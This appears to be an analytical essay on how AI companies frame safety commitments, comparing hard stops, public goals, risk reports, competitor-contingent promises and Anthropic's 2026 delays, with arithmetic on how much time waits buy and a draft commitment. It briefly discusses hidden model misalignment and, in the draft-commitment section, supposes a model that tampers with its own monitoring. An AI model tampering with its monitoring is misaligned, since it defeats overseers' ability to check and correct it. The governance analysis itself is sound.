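In these cases, earlier statements did not stop leaders from changing course. They seem to have had more effect on how leaders described the change. But the table covers only a few leaders, all of whom changed course. It would leave out a leader who privately changed his mind and kept quiet, or one whose past statements kept him from changing his mind.

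### Who makes a slowdown politically impossible?

Company leaders often say that politics limits what they can do. Anthropic partly justified dropping its promise to pause by saying that politicians had come to care more about competitiveness. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

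Critics object that the leaders helped to create this limit. If the head of a leading AI company says that slowing down is untenable, legislators have less reason to try it and rivals have more reason to race, so the prediction can come true partly because influential people made it. Altman also presented AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states in a 2024 newspaper article.

The reply is that executives are only one of many influences on governments, which have their own reasons to want economic growth and to worry about China. An executive who thinks a slowdown won't happen also shouldn't pretend otherwise. And in 2025 Amodei campaigned publicly against an attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted politicians to stay passive.

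Events after Amodei's September essay give the critics some support. Gibson reports that Elon Musk responded with "Dario is right", around the same time as Altman's remark to his staff. By November, a White House accord had recommended industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. But the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people anyway, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed. Endorsing a slowdown is also much easier than carrying one out. A leader who thinks a policy is politically impossible could at least say whether they would support it if others did, so that the prediction isn't mistaken for opposition.

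### A risk statement that can be revised

Vague wording makes it easy to change your view without admitting it. In the 1950s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Someone who says AI "could" be catastrophic can have almost any of those estimates in mind, and can move between them without anyone noticing.

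A statement is easier to revise if it gives a probability, a date, the evidence behind it and what would change its author's mind. One sentence in Amodei's September essay is better than most. He worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He gives a date, but "could be capable" leaves the probability open, and it isn't clear what would count as capable.

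Here is one way to rewrite it, with invented numbers:

> I think there is a 20% chance that by 12 September 2027 an outside evaluator will find that a group of AI agents can take over most of a test network of 10,000 computers and hold it for a week against professional defenders. I base this on the attack on Hugging Face and on how quickly models have improved at hacking this year. Evaluators will run a smaller test in March. I will raise my estimate to about 50% if the agents succeed or lower it to about 10% if they fail, and publish the new figure either way.

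Readers can check whether these numbers fit together. The estimate today should equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is. If *q* is the chance that the agents succeed in March, then:

*50q + 10(1 − q) = 20, so q = 25%*

The speaker therefore gives the agents a 75% chance of failing the March test. If someone would raise their estimate after either result, no value of *q* would work, and they would only be using the test to support what they already believed. Writing down both responses beforehand shows this problem and gives the speaker a prepared reason for changing course.

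The rewritten statement is narrower than the original, since agents might do enormous damage without being able to pass this test. A company's lawyers may also dislike a published probability of disaster. And one forecast is weak evidence of anyone's judgement, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But even a few numerical forecasts with dates can expose a mistake that vague language would hide. In the 2022 debate on threats to humanity, the forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025, so both groups could see that they had expected slower progress.

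## Which forms of commitment bind conduct and leave beliefs free?

A forecast with a number and a date is easy to revise, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A safety promise has to limit what a company does while leaving its staff free to report what they find. AI companies now use at least five kinds of promise, and some meet both requirements much better than others.

| Form | What it rules out | Forecast it depends on | What an honest bad finding costs | Who can see a breach |
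|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Training or releasing a model without the required safeguards | Someone can build the safeguards in time | A delay that could last years | Anyone, if the trigger is a public number, but otherwise mainly staff |
| Public graded goals | Dropping a goal without saying so | The company can meet its dates | Very little | Anyone can see a missed date, but only insiders can judge the work |
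| Duty to report | Going ahead without publishing reasons | Readers can judge those reasons | Criticism, and pressure to act | Anyone can see a late report, but only reviewers can see what is missing |
| Competitor-contingent promise | Going ahead without strong safeguards when far in front, or when all close rivals have them | The company can tell what its rivals are doing | A delay, if the conditions hold | Hardly anyone |
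| Short fixed delay | Using a new model for certain work for a set time | The time is long enough to be useful | Nothing extra, because the delay applies anyway | Staff and evaluators inside the company |

Hard stops restrict conduct the most, but they seem to last only when the company can meet the condition for restarting. OpenAI largely kept its promise to halt in August 2026, when it needed a few weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when its leaders feared a stop of several years. Under the other forms of commitment, a bad finding has milder consequences for the company, usually because they require less of it.

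### Public goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, most with dates. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it can't achieve them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also said falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

The clearest success so far concerns the filters that block help with weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in these filters by 1 January 2027 at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who get past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October, after building an automated attack system and comparing it with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic graded the comparison itself,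 but it had at least specified in the goal what it would compare against.

Another goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on protecting AI systems from the best-resourced attackers. The first phase was due on 15 May. Ten days before that, Anthropic (2026) moved the date to 30 September to use the resources for a different goal on the list. This may have been sensible, but outsiders can't tell a change of priorities from a project in trouble. The same research is part of what Anthropic plans to do once AI has doubled the pace of its progress. In November, six months after postponing the first phase, Anthropic said that this threshold had been met.

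On the day it moved that deadline, Anthropic also decided not to set a new goal for data retention. It had met its earlier goal, which was to complete an analysis of the subject. It said it had begun a major project on data retention and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. Outsiders can't see those processes, so they lost a way to check on the work.

On 19 October Anthropic took on a new task, a policy framework on the pace of AI development. It is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

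When the Roadmap appeared, Mowshowitz saw nothing on it that seemed likely to constrain Anthropic in an important way. The record since partly supports him, because Anthropic did not hold to the goals when resources were short. The filter goal counts in the Roadmap's favour, although Anthropic might have done that work anyway. Goals do leave beliefs free, since staff can conclude that a model is more dangerous than they thought and the company can still meet every goal. But for the same reason, the company can meet every goal and still release that model.

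### Duties to report

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must state whether it thinks its models have crossed its thresholds, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it drops a safeguard that an earlier report described, it must disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report.

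This form gives people the most room to change their minds. A company can rate a risk very low in February and low in August, as Anthropic did for automated research, without breaking or rewriting a promise. It can also express doubt. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and rates many of them separately. It calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely", but finds it only "somewhat likely" that the company's defences would prevent a catastrophe if that misalignment existed. It also lists ways in which the analysis could be wrong. A policy based only on whether a threshold had been crossed would give staff no reason to publish any of this.

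But a report can follow the rules and still give readers too little information. Version 3.4 doesn't require numerical estimates, so the August report could describe an acceleration of almost 2 as "less than 2". A report may also leave out anything from the 30 days before publication, so a new internal model could go unreported for about seven months. If the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it is, but staff who would rather avoid the subject can take longer to decide.

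Reporting doesn't stop a company from going ahead with a model it has just described as dangerous. Anthropic's policy comes closest to a restriction when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. Otherwise, they hear about the decision only afterwards.

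### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay cover only models that have crossed the automated research threshold. They apply when the company has a clear lead, or when every close competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe.

Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries people most. The condition about careful rivals is also demanding because a single exception defeats it. If there were three close competitors, and each had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all three could would be about 51%. With five competitors it would be 33%. (This assumes the companies' chances are independent, and in practice they may copy each other.)

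Anthropic may hardly ever have the significant lead that its promise depends on. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, described American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". The promise also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which gives its staff a reason to overestimate their rivals. The evidence rarely rules out such an overestimate. Google DeepMind's statements in October and November 2026 about how much AI speeds up its research, for example, could support the view that Anthropic has a significant lead or the view that it doesn't. So a promise of this kind can distort a company's beliefs about its rivals' models, just as a hard stop can distort its beliefs about its own.

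Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, which is a statement of intent and rules nothing out.

Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer would pause when its model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers would be notified and pause related work too, and all of them would resume once they had met agreed safety conditions. A company that reported a failure would then not fall far behind its rivals, because they would also have paused. But the simplest version relies on public pressure to make rivals pause, and an agreement between competitors to stop work risks an antitrust suit.

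Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard is easier to keep, because it covers only safeguards of similar cost and doesn't require the company to delay a model while it tries. The promise could spread good safeguards if companies publish enough detail for others to copy them.

### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays that did not depend on competitors. The terms differ:

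| Measure | Terms | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | After 14 days, though Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen it |
| Delay to pretraining the next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
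| Hold on general release of new frontier models | Some launches slipped | When the filters against misuse have improved |

News reports differ on whether the hold on releases was still in force. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as current, while *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) uses the past tense. Customers kept access to existing models. Anthropic also limited its own use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and began moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work.

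Only the 14-day wait is a rule about the future. The other two are steps Anthropic had already taken, and it decides for itself when they end. Amodei said the company delayed pretraining to have time to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

The wait is a good example of a promise that leaves beliefs free. It applies whether staff think the new model is safe, dangerous or hard to judge, so nobody gains by distorting a test result. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and when training is finished. It could also disagree with its critics about what counts as research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models, since a tool that speeds up all the company's software might not count.

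Amodei proposed that a law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much extra waiting Anthropic will accept only if its rivals have to wait too.

#### How much time does a wait buy?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations put AI beyond human control, he points out, the waits would delay that by only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

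The true delay would be smaller, because researchers would carry on with the previous model. If a new model would let them work faster by some factor, the time they lose by waiting for it is:

*time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ factor)*

If the new model would make research 20% faster, the researchers lose 2.3 days by waiting 14 days to use it, because with the model they could have done the same work in 14 ÷ 1.2, or 11.7, days.

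| How much faster research is with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 days | 3 days | 4 days |
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |

At 20%, six of the 14-day waits add up to two weeks. That happens to match a much more detailed forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that 14-day waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Both estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges and assume companies apply the wait to every improvement.

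Lifland's estimate for the six-week pretraining delay is more surprising. He expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because other research continues. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and says the continuing research will make up "some (but far from all)" of it. Both could be right, because the next model may arrive weeks late without much changing when a far more powerful one follows.

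Counting days also leaves out what the company does with them. If more than 100 extra people make the weights much harder to steal, six weeks could be worth more than Lifland's figure suggests. He welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones, but he would prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

It is also unclear how much the delays cost Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to something else, but the delays are still weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would keep a promise that investors hated.

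### Can a flexible promise permit doing nothing?

The strongest objection to the newer forms is that a company could honour all of them and behave as it would have without them. It could set easy goals, publish a report that finds its own risks acceptable, and conclude that its rivals are too close for it to delay. The main safety requirement in version 3.0 was to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Mowshowitz wrote of this requirement, "They decide what is a good argument," and concluded that the policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

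Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that outsiders can compare companies on what they publish. If one company publishes an ambitious roadmap and a frank risk report, rivals without them will look bad. On this view, a company doesn't need to be bound to a fixed standard as long as it has to compete with the others on safety.

Amodei offers some evidence for this kind of competition. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". But he names no company or practice and gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

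The public record is mixed on whether AI companies copy each other's safety commitments. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but governments had asked for them at Seoul. OpenAI brought evaluators into the company soon after Anthropic did, but it had announced plans to involve outsiders in August, before Anthropic made its own promise. Looser terms may spread as well. Anthropic widened its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. Nobody has shown that one company copied another in any of these cases.

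Comparison also works only if companies publish comparable things. An outsider can't rank one company's "low" risk against another's "acceptable" risk. And even if outsiders can tell which company is the most careful, its precautions may be too weak. Karnofsky's reply gives a reason to expect some pressure, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company may choose to do nothing when the pressure is weak. To meet that objection, a promise needs at least one consequence that follows automatically.

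### A draft commitment

The evidence so far suggests a promise in which the automatic consequence is small and grows with the danger. Here is a draft for automated research, with invented numbers:

> On the 15th of January, April, July and October, we will publish our estimate of the probability that our models are improving at least twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. Evaluators who work inside the company will publish their own estimate the same day, with reasons. If a new model beats our earlier ones on a test the evaluators choose, we will not use it for research on later models until employees have had access to it for one day per percentage point of the higher estimate. We may lengthen this wait at any time. We may shorten it only after 90 days' public notice, with reasons, and only for models whose training starts after the notice ends. Any change to these rules for changing the wait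 requires the same notice. This commitment expires on 31 December 2027 if the board has published a decision to end or replace it at least 90 days before. Otherwise it continues for another year.

A probability of 14% would produce the same wait that Anthropic has already adopted, and one of 60 to 90% would produce the wait that Amodei wants in law. The wait grows gradually with the estimate, so a company that lowered its estimate from 50% to 48% would shorten its wait by only two days. The outside review happens on fixed dates, so staff can't avoid it by finding no problems.

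Suppose the evaluators raise a false alarm. The company has opened an enormous data centre, and its models are improving faster for that reason alone. The evaluators put the chance of a doubling at 50%, so each new model has to wait 50 days. But AI is contributing little to the research, and if the newest model would make staff only 5% faster, they lose about two days of work. When better evidence lowers the estimated chance of a doubling to 10% the next quarter, the wait falls to ten days, and nobody has to amend the promise or admit that it was a mistake.

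The draft imposes little burden in this case because a model that doesn't help much is easy to go without. The same wait is a far greater burden when AI is speeding up the research.

Taking the higher of two estimates doesn't help the company catch a danger early if both rely on the same late evidence. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of progress in January, but the benchmark results take most of a year to show it. The higher estimate is 10% in April, 20% in July and 60% in October. In the first nine months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in a year and a half at the old pace, with no wait longer than 20 days.

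A worse gap is that the draft doesn't require the company to lengthen the wait if evaluators find a serious problem. Suppose they discover on the eighth day of a ten-day wait that the new model tampers with its own monitoring. The company could lengthen the wait, but otherwise it would be free to use the model for research two days later. To close this gap, the draft would have to require the company to hold the model back until it had fixed the problem. Such a hard stop would bring back the pressure to reach a convenient finding, though perhaps less of it if the evaluators made the decision.

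**A rival's release.** Finally, suppose the wait is 60 days and a rival launches a much better model in early November. The company gave its staff access to its own new model on 1 November and could work 50% faster with it. The draft restricts only research, so the company can still sell the model, but it can't use the model to develop the next one until 31 December. This delays its progress by about 20 days. If the company gives notice on 10 November that it wants a shorter wait, the change takes effect on 8 February and doesn't cover this model or any other already in training.

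The commitment works as written as long as the company follows it. Executives could call the forbidden work "debugging", and only someone with access to the company's logs would know. They could press the evaluators for a lower figure in January, or look for more lenient evaluators. The board could also repeal the whole commitment, including the paragraph that requires notice.

The company could make repeal harder by putting the draft in the framework that California law requires it to follow. Skipping the promised notice might then be a violation in itself. But the fine is at most $1 million, and a company that is 20 days behind in a close race may decide to pay it.
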